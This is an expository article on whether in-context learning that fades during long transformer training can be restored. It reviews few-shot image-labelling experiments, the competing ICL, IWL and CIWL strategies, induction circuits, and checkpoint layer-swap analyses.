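# Whether in-context learning that fades during transformer training can be restored

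## The task, the competing strategies and what restoration means

In-context learning (ICL) is a neural network's ability to use examples in its current input to answer, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a language model uses ICL when it is given a few English words with their French translations and then translates a new one. The procedure for reading the examples is stored in the weights, so further training can overwrite it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to label images. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reports that ICL can rise and then fade while the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, keeps falling.

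Researchers call this transience. It raises the questions of whether a network that has lost ICL still retains some of it, and whether ICL can be restored. The word "restoration" needs careful use, since several quite different experimental results could be called that.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which in these experiments are images and labels. An embedding step turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers (typically 64 of them in the image-labelling experiments), and adds a record of the token's position. From then on each position in the sequence has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own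 and the layers communicate through it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a standard layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors before the layer and h″ for the vectors after it. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, an early layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

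An attention head moves information from one position to another. From the vector at each position, it computes three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then turns the degrees of match into weights that add up to one. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The values contain the information to be moved, and the head writes their weighted average into the stream at the current position.

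An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. Several studies link MLPs to retrieving stored facts. Even so, much of the work on the mechanisms behind fading ICL uses attention-only networks, which are easier to analyze. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector at the last position into one score for each possible label.

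Layers can also build on one another. A head in layer 2 computes its keys and values from the stream after layer 1 has written to it, so layer 1 can change where layer 2 attends (which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition) or what layer 2 passes on (V-composition). A network with a single attention layer cannot do this. Apart from statistics about which token follows which, it can learn only skip-trigrams, which are fixed rules of the form "if this token appears earlier and that one is current, raise the score of a third".

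### The few-shot task

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, devised the task that most of the later experiments are based on. They wanted to know why ICL appears in networks that nobody trained for it, and they suspected that the training data was the cause. Their images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class with a number as its label, and each drawing is an exemplar. The network receives eight exemplar-label pairs, called the context, and then one more exemplar, called the query, whose label it must give. Each class keeps the same label throughout training, whereas in older few-shot training researchers reshuffled the labels for every sequence, which forced the network to use the context.

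In some of the training sequences, called bursty, the query's class appeared three times in the context, each time with its label. A second class also appeared three times, so repeating the most common label would not work. A network can solve a bursty sequence by reading the context or by remembering the label from earlier sequences. In the remaining sequences, the images were drawn at random from the whole collection, so the context rarely helped.

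Chan and colleagues found more ICL and less reliance on memory as the share of bursty sequences grew. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, also increased ICL and reduced reliance on memory. So did variation within classes. Networks that always saw the same drawing of a character showed less ICL than networks that saw all 20 drawings. This surprised the researchers, since variation makes the problem harder, but it apparently hampers memorising more than reading from the context. Giving each class several possible labels helped ICL too. Recurrent networks, an older design, never got above chance on ICL with the same data and a matched number of parameters, so the data alone do not explain the ability.

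Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, cut the task down to two exemplar-label pairs and a query, which is short enough to work through by hand. Every training sequence is bursty. Their network has two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, and it must learn 12,800 classes.

### Three routes to the same label

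Suppose that throughout training, class X always has label 24 and class Y always has label 25. A training sequence might be X 24, Y 25, followed by another drawing of X as the query. A network can reach the correct answer, 24, in three ways.

With in-context learning (ICL), the network matches the query to the X in the context and outputs the label next to it, regardless of X's label in earlier sequences. With in-weights learning (IWL), it uses the association between X and 24 stored in its weights during training, without relying on the context. With context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), it uses the stored association only to pick the right label from those in the context. Singh and colleagues introduced the term CIWL in their 2025 paper, after finding that this strategy, rather than pure IWL, takes over when ICL fades.

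All three routes give 24, so we cannot tell from a low training loss which one a network is using. The strategies are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. Singh and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that ICL can depend partly on stored information, and that behaviour that looks like IWL may involve simple copying from the context. Research on language models also uses the term ICL more broadly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures ICL by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model could presumably improve on that measure through something like CIWL, which would not count as ICL in the image task.

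### Four tests that separate the routes

To tell the strategies apart, researchers change the context so that the strategies give different answers. In the table, the query is always a drawing of class X. P and Q are two other classes, whose trained labels are 31 and 58.

| Sequence | Context | ICL gives | IWL gives | CIWL gives | Counted as correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | – |
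| ICL evaluator | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | 24, outside the two labels scored | 0 or 1, a guess | 0 | 1/2 |
| IWL evaluator | P 31, Q 58 | 31 or 58 | 24 | 31 or 58 | 24 | 1 in the number of labels |
| CIWL evaluator | P 24, Q 58 | 24 or 58, a guess | 24 | 24 | 24 | 1/2 |
| Flip evaluator | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 1/2 |

The ICL evaluator randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to the two classes, so labels memorized during training don't help. Chan and colleagues ran this test on characters the network had never seen, and found only slightly higher accuracy on familiar ones. They compared only the network's scores for 0 and 1, because a network that has merely learned to repeat some label from the context will be right half the time. That accuracy is chance level with two possible labels, but would look impressive with 1,600.

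This way of scoring can also reveal an ability that a network does not use reliably. Chan and colleagues trained some networks on a skewed distribution, in which the frequency of a class is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. These networks kept both ICL and, for the common classes, IWL. They did very well on the ICL evaluator when only the two context labels were considered, but their accuracy was relatively lower when all labels counted, because they were less likely to output a label from the context at all.

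The IWL evaluation has to count every label as a possible answer because the correct one is missing from the context. Chance accuracy was therefore 1/1,600 in most of the 2022 experiments and 1/12,800, or about 0.008%, in the two-layer network of 2025. That network reached 0.08% after its longest run, which Singh and colleagues say may be a trace of IWL or noise.

The CIWL evaluator pairs the correct label with a randomly chosen exemplar of another class, so ICL has no matching exemplar to use. Pure IWL would also score high on this evaluator, so diagnosing CIWL requires both a high score there and a near-chance score on the IWL evaluator.

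Only the flip evaluator puts the context and the stored association in conflict while making both answers available. An accuracy of 1 means that ICL dominates, and 0 means that CIWL dominates. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous because it can result from an even balance between the strategies or from blind guessing, so it has to be read alongside the other tests. The flip evaluator is also the stricter test of ICL. In a shorter trial with 12,800 classes, Singh and colleagues saw flip accuracy rise above 0.5 and then fall while accuracy on the ordinary ICL evaluator had not yet declined. Any claim that ICL has recovered therefore depends on which evaluator was used. A good score on the ICL evaluator shows that a network can read labels from the context when no stored answer competes with them, whereas a good flip score shows that it follows the context even when a stored association conflicts with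 it.

Researchers can also block one of the strategies during training. In ICL-only data, the pairing of classes and labels is redrawn for every sequence, so X may go with 24 in one sequence and 7 in the next, and the model has no lasting pairing to memorise. CIWL-only data have the same form as the CIWL evaluator. The context contains the correct label but no exemplar of the query's class, so ICL cannot solve these sequences.

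### The induction circuit

A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour. The best-understood candidate for ICL is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads in different layers. Here is how it works on the sequence X, 24, Y, 25, X, where the final X is the query.

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head at each label attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token into the label's residual stream. Position 2 now carries "24" together with "X came before me", and position 4 carries "25" together with "Y came before me".
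2. In layer 2, the induction head forms a query from the X at position 5 and compares it with the keys at the earlier positions. Thanks to step 1, the key at position 2 contains X, and the two match.
3. The induction head attends to position 2 and copies the label it finds there, 24, into the stream at position 5.
4. The unembedding turns this into a high score for 24.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on random repeated sequences. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it raises the score of that token. This rule, written [A][B] … [A] → [B], holds whatever A and B are, so it is an algorithm rather than a table of memorised pairs. The image task needs a looser version because the two drawings of X are similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues have causal evidence that induction heads account for most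 ICL in small attention-only networks, but their evidence for large language models is mainly correlational.

The circuit is of little use until both matching and copying are in place. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network on ICL-only data with 50 characters and five labels. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while. Random guessing among five labels would give 20%, so the network had evidently learned to choose between the two labels in the context, but not which of them was correct. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. They tracked each head's induction strength, which is its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one.

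According to Singh and colleagues, CIWL and ICL both end with a head copying a label from the context, but they differ in where that head attends. In the flip sequence X 25, Y 24, with X as the query, an induction head attends from the query to position 2, because X comes just before 25. Under CIWL, the head attends to position 4, because training has tied X to 24. Since the copying is the same, it is at least plausible that some of ICL's machinery remains after ICL fades.

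### What "restored" can mean

A claim to have recovered or saved ICL that has faded in a network could refer to at least four different findings, each requiring its own evidence.

Restoration may only mean that components survive, so that heads that once served ICL still do the same job late in training, although the network no longer answers from the context. Finding a similar attention pattern is weak evidence for this, as is using a probe (a small classifier that reads information off the network's internal activity) to find the right information, because both are correlations. Barez and colleagues do not count probing as mechanistic evidence without a causal intervention. Singh and colleagues carried out such an intervention by transplanting the second layer and unembedding from the end of training into earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and testing whether the earlier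 behaviour persisted.

Switching a component off and looking for damage is less reliable, because a head can perform the task well and still look dispensable. In the 2024 network, Singh and colleagues found that switching off any one of the weaker second-layer heads barely lowered accuracy. Switching off the strongest lowered it by only about one percentage point, because the other heads compensated, yet that head reached 98% on its own. Even when an experiment firmly shows that parts survive, the faded network still fails the ICL tests.

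In prevention, unlike restoration, ICL never fades. Singh and colleagues prevented fading with L2 regularization, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero during training. Showing prevention requires two runs that differ only in the intervention, and both must continue well past the point at which ICL fades in the untreated run. The 2022 experiments, for example, stopped after 500,000 steps, too early to show fading in the setting that favoured ICL most. Successful prevention does not show whether the same penalty would help a network that has already lost ICL.

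A researcher who kept a checkpoint from the period of strong ICL can also put old weights back. Loading the whole checkpoint restores the ability trivially, so loading only part of it is more informative. Singh and colleagues held the embedding and first layer at their values from a chosen checkpoint, let the rest of the network take its later values, and found that behaviour stayed roughly as it had been at that checkpoint. Supporting a claim of this kind requires evaluator scores from before and after the swap, and the same scores for swaps of other parts. Such experiments locate the change that made ICL fade, but they cannot show that the faded network still contained what was restored, because that came from the saved checkpoint.

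The claim that new training has revived ICL needs the most evidence. If a faded network's ICL score rises when it is trained on ICL-only data, it may simply have learned ICL anew, because a network with random starting weights might have learned just as fast from the same data. The claim therefore needs a comparison with a network trained from scratch, using the same architecture, data and training settings. Only faster learning by the faded network would suggest that something left over from its earlier training helped.

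Singh and colleagues made a comparison of this sort in 2025. A network trained from scratch on ICL-only data learned very slowly. Another learned quickly after receiving the second layer and unembedding of a network in which ICL had faded, with these weights clamped (held fixed) while the rest trained. This tests whether the inherited weights are useful, but it does not show that an intact faded network can recover as a whole. The head start also need not come from earlier ICL, because a layer that copies labels could help any network that has to copy labels. Testing this requires a further comparison using weights from a network that learned CIWL on CIWL-only data and never went through a period of ICL. The choice of test also matters, because a retrained network may pass the ICL evaluator while its stored associations still determine its answers on the flip evaluator.

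## Long training runs in which in-context learning rises and fades

Testing whether ICL can be restored requires a network that has lost it, and producing one takes a long training run. The 500,000 steps of the 2022 experiments were too few for ICL to fade in the setting that favoured it most. Chan and colleagues did see ICL fade in some runs where only part of the training data was bursty. That fading is easy to explain, because a non-bursty sequence rarely contains an example of the query's class. The network then has to answer from memory, so ICL alone can never minimise the loss. It was less obvious that ICL would fade when the context always contained the answer.

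### The twelve-layer runs of 2023

In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained a network in that most favourable setting for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. The network has 12 layers, each with an MLP and eight attention heads, and the vectors in its residual stream have length 64 (the network's width). An image encoder, trained with the rest of the network, turns each drawing into a vector of that length. The network has to learn 1,600 Omniglot classes with 20 exemplars each. Each context has eight exemplar-label pairs, as in 2022, and every sequence is bursty, so the network can always work out the label from the context.

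Accuracy on the ICL evaluator rose to a peak and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the IWL evaluator rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Two runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern. Someone watching only the loss would have seen steady improvement, and Singh and colleagues warn that developers could lose ICL this way without noticing.

The loss can keep falling even after the network answers every training sequence correctly, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss from about 0.010 to 0.001. Singh and colleagues suspected that ICL is at a disadvantage in lowering the loss this far, because an attention head always leaves some weight on the wrong positions and so never matches the query to the context perfectly. A stored association needs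 no match in the context. This was a conjecture in 2023, though it fits their later finding that ICL persists when the query is identical to an exemplar in the context.

Singh and colleagues count about 1.87 × 10²⁷ possible sequences, and 50 million steps of 32 sequences use only 1.6 billion, so the network didn't run out of new ones. (Their paper gives 640 million sequences for the run, which doesn't match the step count and batch size.) But each of the 1,600 classes serves as the query about a million times over a full run, which gives the network ample opportunity to memorise its label.

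The slow rise on the IWL evaluator probably understates how much the network came to rely on memory. During training, the context always included the correct label. The IWL evaluator removes it, which produces a kind of sequence that never appeared in training. In a shorter trial, Singh and colleagues put the correct label back, as in the CIWL evaluator, and accuracy was higher and began to rise sooner.

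The trial also included the flip evaluator. With 1,600 classes, flip accuracy rose but stayed below 0.5, so even at its peak the network followed the trained labels more often than the labels in context. The trial used fixed image vectors from a pretrained encoder, and fading seems to come sooner with fixed vectors, so these results may not carry over exactly to the main runs. Still, a network can peak on the ICL evaluator without ICL ever being its dominant strategy.

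### Depth, classes, exemplars and skew

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data, and compared how high ICL peaked, when it peaked and how steeply it declined. Depth made no consistent difference. ICL peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in a 12-layer one, and it declined about equally steeply at every depth they tried.

A more recent experiment suggests that depth may matter after all. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on almost the same task for 40 million steps, with four seeds each, and tested ICL on ten characters held out of training. ICL again rose early and declined gradually as IWL improved. However, their ordinary 12-layer network kept less ICL than two alternatives that also apply 12 layers to each input. One is a looped network, which runs the same four layers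 three times. The other is a grown network, which starts with four layers and reaches twelve during training by duplicating layers from its middle. The grown network ended up with about the same ICL and IWL accuracy as an ordinary four-layer network, so the extra depth in itself did little harm. Instead, having twelve independent layers from the start seems to hurt ICL. The ordinary 12-layer network was also the best of these at IWL, so the better ICL of the looped and grown networks came with weaker IWL.

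Changes to the data had clearer effects in the 2023 runs. Increasing the exemplars per class from 10 to 15 to 20 raised the peak but made the decline steeper, while increasing the classes from 1,600 to 12,800 raised the peak and made the decline gentler. Since both changes enlarge the dataset, Singh and colleagues also fixed its size at 256,000 images and divided the images in two ways. With 12,800 classes of 20 exemplars, ICL still faded, but it peaked higher and lasted longer than with 1,600 classes of 160. When the number of classes stayed at 1,600, 160 exemplars per class gave worse results than 20, so variation within classes helps ICL only up to a point. Singh and colleagues suggest that more classes help because each class then comes up less often.

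Real data are rarely spread evenly over classes. To imitate this, Singh and colleagues drew the classes from a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of a class depends on its rank x in order of frequency:

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

With an exponent α of 0, all classes are equally common, as in the main runs. With α = 1, which gives the skewed distribution of the 2022 experiments, ICL peaked much later and declined slowly, and a network stopped partway through training again had both ICL and some IWL. With α = 2, ICL never appeared. The most common of 1,600 classes then accounts for about 61% of all draws and the top ten for about 94%, so a network can solve most of the task by memorising a handful of labels.

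Handwritten characters might be a special case, so Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with token embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words and word pieces. They took the embeddings from the four LLaMA 1 models and grouped similar ones into 3,200 classes of five. One class consists of five spellings of "flag". Grouping the tokens twice for each model gave eight datasets, and ICL faded on all of them. It peaked lower and faded sooner than with images, as one might expect from a dataset half the size of the original. For one set of starting weights, ICL never appeared. These experiments show that fading doesn't depend on images, but they are still very different from training on language, because the network labelled isolated tokens rather than processing text.

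### Width and competition

ICL declines even though it continues to solve the task. Singh and colleagues suspected that ICL and IWL compete for room in the residual stream, where what one strategy writes can interfere with the other. If so, a wider network, which has more room, should keep ICL for longer. As they increased the width, ICL did decline more slowly, and it also peaked higher.

This result alone doesn't establish that the two strategies compete, since wider networks might simply be better at ICL. Singh and colleagues therefore trained networks of different widths on data that only one of the strategies could solve. Extra width gave no consistent benefit on ICL-only data, but it did help on IWL-only data, where the context never contained the query's class. So wider networks are better at memorising, yet they keep ICL longer when both strategies are available. If ICL faded simply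 because memorisation had become good enough to replace it, wider networks should have lost it sooner. Singh and colleagues concluded that the extra width reduces interference between the two strategies.

This argument is reasonable but indirect. It rules out one other explanation without measuring what the heads and MLPs write into the stream, and Singh and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The IWL-only control may also have tested a different strategy from the one that displaced ICL. In the two-layer network of 2025, CIWL replaced ICL, and CIWL requires the correct label in the context. The IWL-only data never included that label, so the control measured how width affects a related strategy. L2 regularization provides some support for the argument, since it slowed fading when applied to the MLPs or the image encoder but not when applied only to attention.

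### The two-layer reproduction of 2025

In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning with the small two-layer, attention-only network described earlier, again with a width of 64. They used 20 exemplars for each of 12,800 classes. They plotted their results against training sequences instead of steps, with 32 sequences per step. For all the evaluators in those plots, they compared only the scores of the two labels in the context, so chance is always 0.5.

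Accuracy was flat at first. Then ICL appeared and flip accuracy rose sharply, so ICL was the dominant strategy. From about 3 million to 20 million sequences, ICL and CIWL coexisted while flip accuracy fell below 0.5 and toward 0. By the end, the network scored 98.7% on the CIWL evaluator, and its ICL had disappeared.

Singh and colleagues then extended the same run to 16 times its original length. CIWL accuracy levelled off at a high value, even with all 12,800 labels as candidates, while pure IWL accuracy stayed close to zero. CIWL was therefore unlikely to be another temporary stage on the way to pure IWL.

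The result held up across random seeds. Changing the order of the training data made almost no difference, and changing the starting weights shifted the timing but not the shape of the curves. The result was more sensitive to the network's design. The two-layer network developed ICL when it learned its own representation of each token's position, but not with two standard alternatives, the fixed sinusoidal encoding used in the 2023 runs and rotary embeddings. Singh and colleagues think a previous-token head may otherwise be too hard for a small network to learn.

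With 1,600 classes of 20 exemplars, the rise and fall of ICL was smaller, and ICL never became dominant on the flip evaluator. With five exemplars per class, ICL didn't appear. Singh and colleagues suspect that CIWL forms too quickly when there are few classes to memorise.

The small network completed the whole cycle in 20 million sequences, or 625,000 steps, which is only slightly longer than Chan and colleagues had trained their 12-layer networks. Larger networks go through the cycle much more slowly. When Singh and colleagues used the 12-layer set-up again in 2025, ICL had not faded completely by the end of the run. It is therefore worth checking whether ICL described as transient in a large network had disappeared or was only declining. ICL may be easier to restore while it is still declining than after CIWL has taken over completely.

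### A return without any intervention

Singh and colleagues added MLPs, which most transformers used in practice have, to a variant of the two-layer network. With 12,800 classes of 20 exemplars, the curves resembled those of the attention-only network. With five exemplars per class, ICL rose, faded and then rose again during the same run, without any change to the data or restoration of earlier weights. ICL did not return in the attention-only network trained on the same data.

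This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that in-context learning can return after it fades, but it comes from only one combination of network and data, and the cause is unknown. The surviving circuit may have regained its influence, or the network may have built a new one. The comparison with the attention-only network suggests that the MLPs are involved, though it doesn't show how.

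If ICL can fade and return, the state of a small network with MLPs at the end of a run may not be its final state. Singh and colleagues considered it difficult to say where these networks would settle, so they restricted their main analysis to attention-only networks. The same caution applies to the 12-layer runs of 2023, which also had MLPs. Singh and colleagues stopped some of those runs once ICL was clearly declining, so they would have missed a later return. Most of the runs lasted 50 million steps with no reported return, so returns can hardly be common on that timescale, but the curves don't rule them out.

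### Fading in a different classification task

The runs described so far all use versions of the same few-shot task. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) reproduced the rise and fade of in-context learning on a different task. They placed five random "class vectors" on a sphere and assigned every other point on it to the class with the nearest vector. The network received 30 labelled points, six per class, and had to label a new one without ever seeing the class vectors.

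Normally every context has its own class vectors, so there is nothing to memorise. To make memorising possible, Dragutinović and colleagues trained repeatedly on only m fixed sets of class vectors. They then measured ICL on contexts with newly drawn class vectors, where knowing the old sets doesn't help. The network had one single-head attention layer followed by an MLP.

The outcome depended on m. With two sets, the network seemed to memorise them immediately and ICL barely appeared. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, ICL rose and then slowly faded. With 512 or 2,048, it lasted longer, much as having more classes slows fading in the image task. In the run with 16 sets, accuracy on the training sets kept improving while accuracy on new sets fell.

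Dragutinović and colleagues call the memorised solution IWL, but it must depend on the context. The same point on the sphere can belong to different classes in different sets, so the network still has to use the examples to identify which set applies. In this respect the solution resembles CIWL, which also uses the context to narrow down what the network has memorised.

The small network also let them look directly at its weights. They had shown mathematically that a single attention layer can classify by a weighted vote:

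score of class k = a × (sum of wᵢ over the context points i labelled k)

wᵢ = exp(b xᵢ·x) / Σⱼ exp(b xⱼ·x)

Here x is the new point, the xᵢ are the points in the context, and a and b are constants that the network can learn. The product xᵢ·x is larger when the two points are closer, so nearby examples count for more. Dragutinović and colleagues also showed that this vote amounts to one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, on the examples in the context. At the peak of ICL, the trained weights resembled this solution, with some noise. By the end of training, they had changed and no longer seemed to implement it. The researchers found the later weights harder to interpret, partly because the MLP may have taken over some of the computation.

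The network here uses no induction circuit. Each token combines a point with its label, so the network needs no previous-token head to join them, and one attention layer is enough. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also reports fading in settings where a network never learns induction heads. Fading therefore isn't limited to networks with the induction circuit, which researchers have studied most closely. Findings about what remains of that circuit may not apply to networks that do ICL in some other way.

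### What a falling score leaves open

Accuracy curves show when a network stops answering from the context, but not what has changed inside it. Training may have overwritten the circuit behind in-context learning. It may instead have left most of the circuit intact but changed what one part does. Or the circuit may still work, but other parts of the network add more to the score of a different label.

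The two-layer network illustrates the last possibility. For a time during the decline, its flip accuracy was below 0.5 while it still scored above chance on the ICL evaluator. It could use labels from the context but no longer did so when a trained label was available. Someone who saw only the flip scores might have concluded that the ability was already lost.

An ability can be fully present even when its test score is close to zero. The same network relied on stored associations about its 12,800 classes for nearly every answer, yet its accuracy on the IWL evaluator suggested that it had stored almost nothing about them. The associations became visible as soon as the correct label was in the context. A test that doesn't let the network use ICL could miss it in a similar way. Singh and colleagues had to swap layers between checkpoints to find out what was left of the circuit. In the two-layer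 network, the swaps suggested that training had altered the circuit, mainly in its first layer.

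## Which parts of the circuit survive

To find out what remains of ICL in a faded network, we need to know how its replacement works. In the 2025 two-layer network, the replacement was CIWL, as shown by final scores of 98.7% on the CIWL evaluator and 0.08% on the IWL evaluator.

Singh and colleagues checked whether a weak form of pure IWL contributed to the CIWL score. They switched off every attention head, which left only the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding and cut the network off from its context. The network still scored the correct label above the other context label 62.5% of the time. When they instead removed the direct path and kept the heads' attention patterns and values unchanged, accuracy fell only to 96.7%. The direct path stores some associations between classes and labels, but the attention heads can carry out CIWL almost entirely without it.

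### Second-layer heads copy the trained label

Suppose a CIWL sequence contains the pairs P 24 and Q 58, followed by a drawing of X as the query, and X's trained label is 24. At the end of training, the second-layer heads attend from the query to 24 even though it follows a drawing of P, and they do this whether 24 is in the first pair or the second. The heads then copy 24 into the residual stream at the query's position. This amounts to a skip-trigram linking X and 24, and the network needs one for each of its 12,800 classes.

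Singh and colleagues tested whether the second-layer heads copy the labels they attend to, which attention patterns alone cannot show. They clamped the attention of one head at a time, with the other heads in that layer switched off. They put a chosen share of the head's attention on the correct label and the rest on the incorrect one, then measured accuracy over 5,000 CIWL sequences. Accuracy rose almost proportionally with the correct label's share. Each of the eight heads therefore promotes whichever label it attends to, and errors arise mainly when it attends to the wrong one.

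First-layer heads might also contribute to the answer directly. Singh and colleagues tested this by running the network twice. In the first run, they recorded the second layer's attention patterns and values. In the second, they reused these recordings and removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output. Accuracy on the CIWL evaluator fell only from 98.7% to 98.5%. In the 2024 network, which could only use ICL, Singh and colleagues found a similarly small drop, from 99.99% to 99.98%. Under both strategies, the second-layer heads produce the answer, and the first layer matters because of what it supplies to them.

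### What the first layer supplies

When Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's output without restoring any recorded values, CIWL accuracy dropped sharply. A second-layer head could depend on the first layer for its queries, keys or values. To test each dependence separately, they removed the first layer's output again but held two of the three at their recorded values, so that only the third lost its input from the first layer.

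| Second-layer vectors that lose the first layer's output | Accuracy on the CIWL evaluator |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Queries | 95.4% |
| Values | 59.3% |
| Keys | 57.5% |

Losing either the keys or the values destroys most of the in-context learning ability, measured against a chance accuracy of 50%. The heads need proper keys to find the right label and proper values to pass it on correctly. The queries hardly need the first layer, presumably because the query image already contains what the second layer has to match.

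This dependence is surprising because a single attention layer can implement skip-trigrams. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by training a one-layer network on the same bursty data. It learned CIWL as well as the two-layer network did, and all of its heads attended to the correct label and copied it. ICL never appeared, as expected with a single layer.

The two-layer network relies heavily on its first layer even though its final strategy doesn't strictly need it, possibly because the induction circuit also depends on that layer. Induction heads get their keys from the first layer and, in the 2024 network, part of their values too. The 2025 two-layer network had induction heads while ICL was strong, so CIWL may have been using the same second-layer heads.

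### The first layer changes its role

While ICL is strong, some first-layer heads attend from each label to the exemplar just before it. As ICL fades, the first-layer heads shift to attending from each label to itself. Together, these patterns account for most of the first layer's attention at the label positions. They look similar on training sequences and on the evaluators, so the unusual test sequences don't seem to cause them. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Singh and colleagues describe the CIWL circuit as having the same second layer as the induction circuit, but a first layer that attends to itself.

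The second-layer heads also appear to change. On flip sequences, their induction strength rises as ICL appears, then falls below zero as CIWL takes over. But a second-layer head can start attending to a different label without any change in its own weights, because it computes its keys from a stream that the first layer has already altered. We therefore can't conclude from these curves alone that training rewrote the induction heads.

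Singh and colleagues suggest that the self-attending heads may learn to map each label to a prototype, a vector resembling a typical image of the class that had this label in training. The table traces the flip sequence X 25, Y 24, with X as the query. In training, X had label 24 and Y had label 25.

| Step | Under ICL | Under CIWL, if the prototype hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 adds to the first label, 25 | Information about X, the exemplar before it | A prototype of Y |
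| Layer 1 adds to the second label, 24 | Information about Y, the exemplar before it | A prototype of X |
| Layer 2 attends from the query X to | The first label | The second label |
| Layer 2 copies | 25 | 24 |

On this account, the second layer under both strategies attends to a label position whose key resembles the query image and copies that label. The strategies differ in whether the image-like information at that position comes from the context or from the weights.

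The prototype hypothesis remains unconfirmed. Researchers can rotate the coordinates that a head uses internally without changing its behaviour, so the individual numbers inside it have no fixed meaning. The associations may also be spread over several heads. Singh and colleagues mention both difficulties. They rely instead on indirect evidence that the second layer keeps its function, which they get by mixing weights from different points in training.

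### Swapping layers between checkpoints

For these experiments, they divided the network into two halves. The first half contains the embedding and the first attention layer, and the second contains the second attention layer and the unembedding. They then combined halves from different checkpoints of the same run and tested the combinations on the evaluators without further training.

One experiment paired the second half of the network from the end of training, when ICL had disappeared, with the first half from each earlier checkpoint. Each combination behaved much like the original network had at the checkpoint that supplied the first half. ICL rose and faded at the same points, and flip accuracy followed its original course. If the final second layer could support only CIWL, none of the combinations should have shown ICL. The only exception to the match was the initial flat stretch, before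 the original network had formed its second-layer circuits. After that, changes in the second half made little difference to behaviour.

In the other experiment, Singh and colleagues froze the first half at a chosen checkpoint and paired it with the second half from later checkpoints. The accuracies of these combinations stayed roughly flat, at about the level of the chosen checkpoint. A first half from the period of strong ICL kept producing ICL, and one from the middle of the decline kept producing the same mixture of ICL and CIWL. If the second half drove the switch, the combinations should have moved from ICL to CIWL as the original network did.

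In the two experiments, changing the first half is enough to reproduce the whole transition, while changing the second half produces almost none of it. The second-layer weights could still be drifting in ways that don't affect the answers.

We also can't tell from the swaps which component of the first half is responsible, because each swap replaces the learned embeddings of labels and positions along with the first-layer heads. The change in attention patterns suggests that the heads are responsible, but the embeddings they read could cause part of the switch.

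### What the swaps restore

Joining the first half of the network from the peak of ICL to the second half from the end of training restores ICL. The combined network even follows the context on flip sequences. The second-layer heads used for CIWL at the end of training can therefore still act as induction heads when they receive the right input.

The restoration nevertheless depends on old weights, because the previous-token heads come from the saved checkpoint. Without them, the second layer has no record of which exemplar came before which label. In the faded network, the first half supplies the information for CIWL instead. The experiment therefore shows that one part of the ICL circuit survived and that the other part still works with it when restored. It gives no evidence that the final network contains a complete ICL circuit that some other process is suppressing.

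More of the first layer may survive than the swaps show. In 2024, Singh and colleagues treated a previous-token head's attention and its copying as separate steps, clamping only the attention in some training runs and both in others. Fading might change where the first-layer heads attend but leave their ability to copy an exemplar mostly intact, or the heads might lose both abilities. A checkpoint swap can't separate these cases because it replaces all the weights involved.

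A more direct test would keep the final weights and force the first-layer heads to attend to the previous token. If ICL returned, the faded network would still contain everything ICL needs except the correct attention pattern. The prototype hypothesis gives some reason to doubt this would work well, since under it the same heads would have learned to turn labels into image-like vectors. But one head might be able to both copy the previous token's content and convert labels, because images and labels could occupy different directions in the residual stream.

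### Blocking and removing first-layer heads

ICL emerges before CIWL takes over. To test whether the network has to learn ICL first and then convert that circuit, Singh and colleagues prevented all first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training on bursty data. ICL never emerged, while CIWL developed along much the same curve as usual. This shows that ICL in this network depends on previous-token attention and that CIWL doesn't depend on earlier ICL.

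The second layer may survive simply because CIWL continues to use its heads. They are not necessarily left over from ICL, since the network also develops CIWL when ICL has never existed. This result doesn't establish whether second-layer heads formed without ICL can also support ICL. Testing that requires training with inherited weights.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether ICL depends on particular first-layer heads. In their main run, the attention patterns suggested that heads 1, 4 and 7 attended to the previous token. They switched off these three heads in checkpoints from around the peak of ICL, between about 3 million and 15 million sequences. Accuracy on the ICL evaluator dropped to chance, so ICL depended on these heads at that stage.

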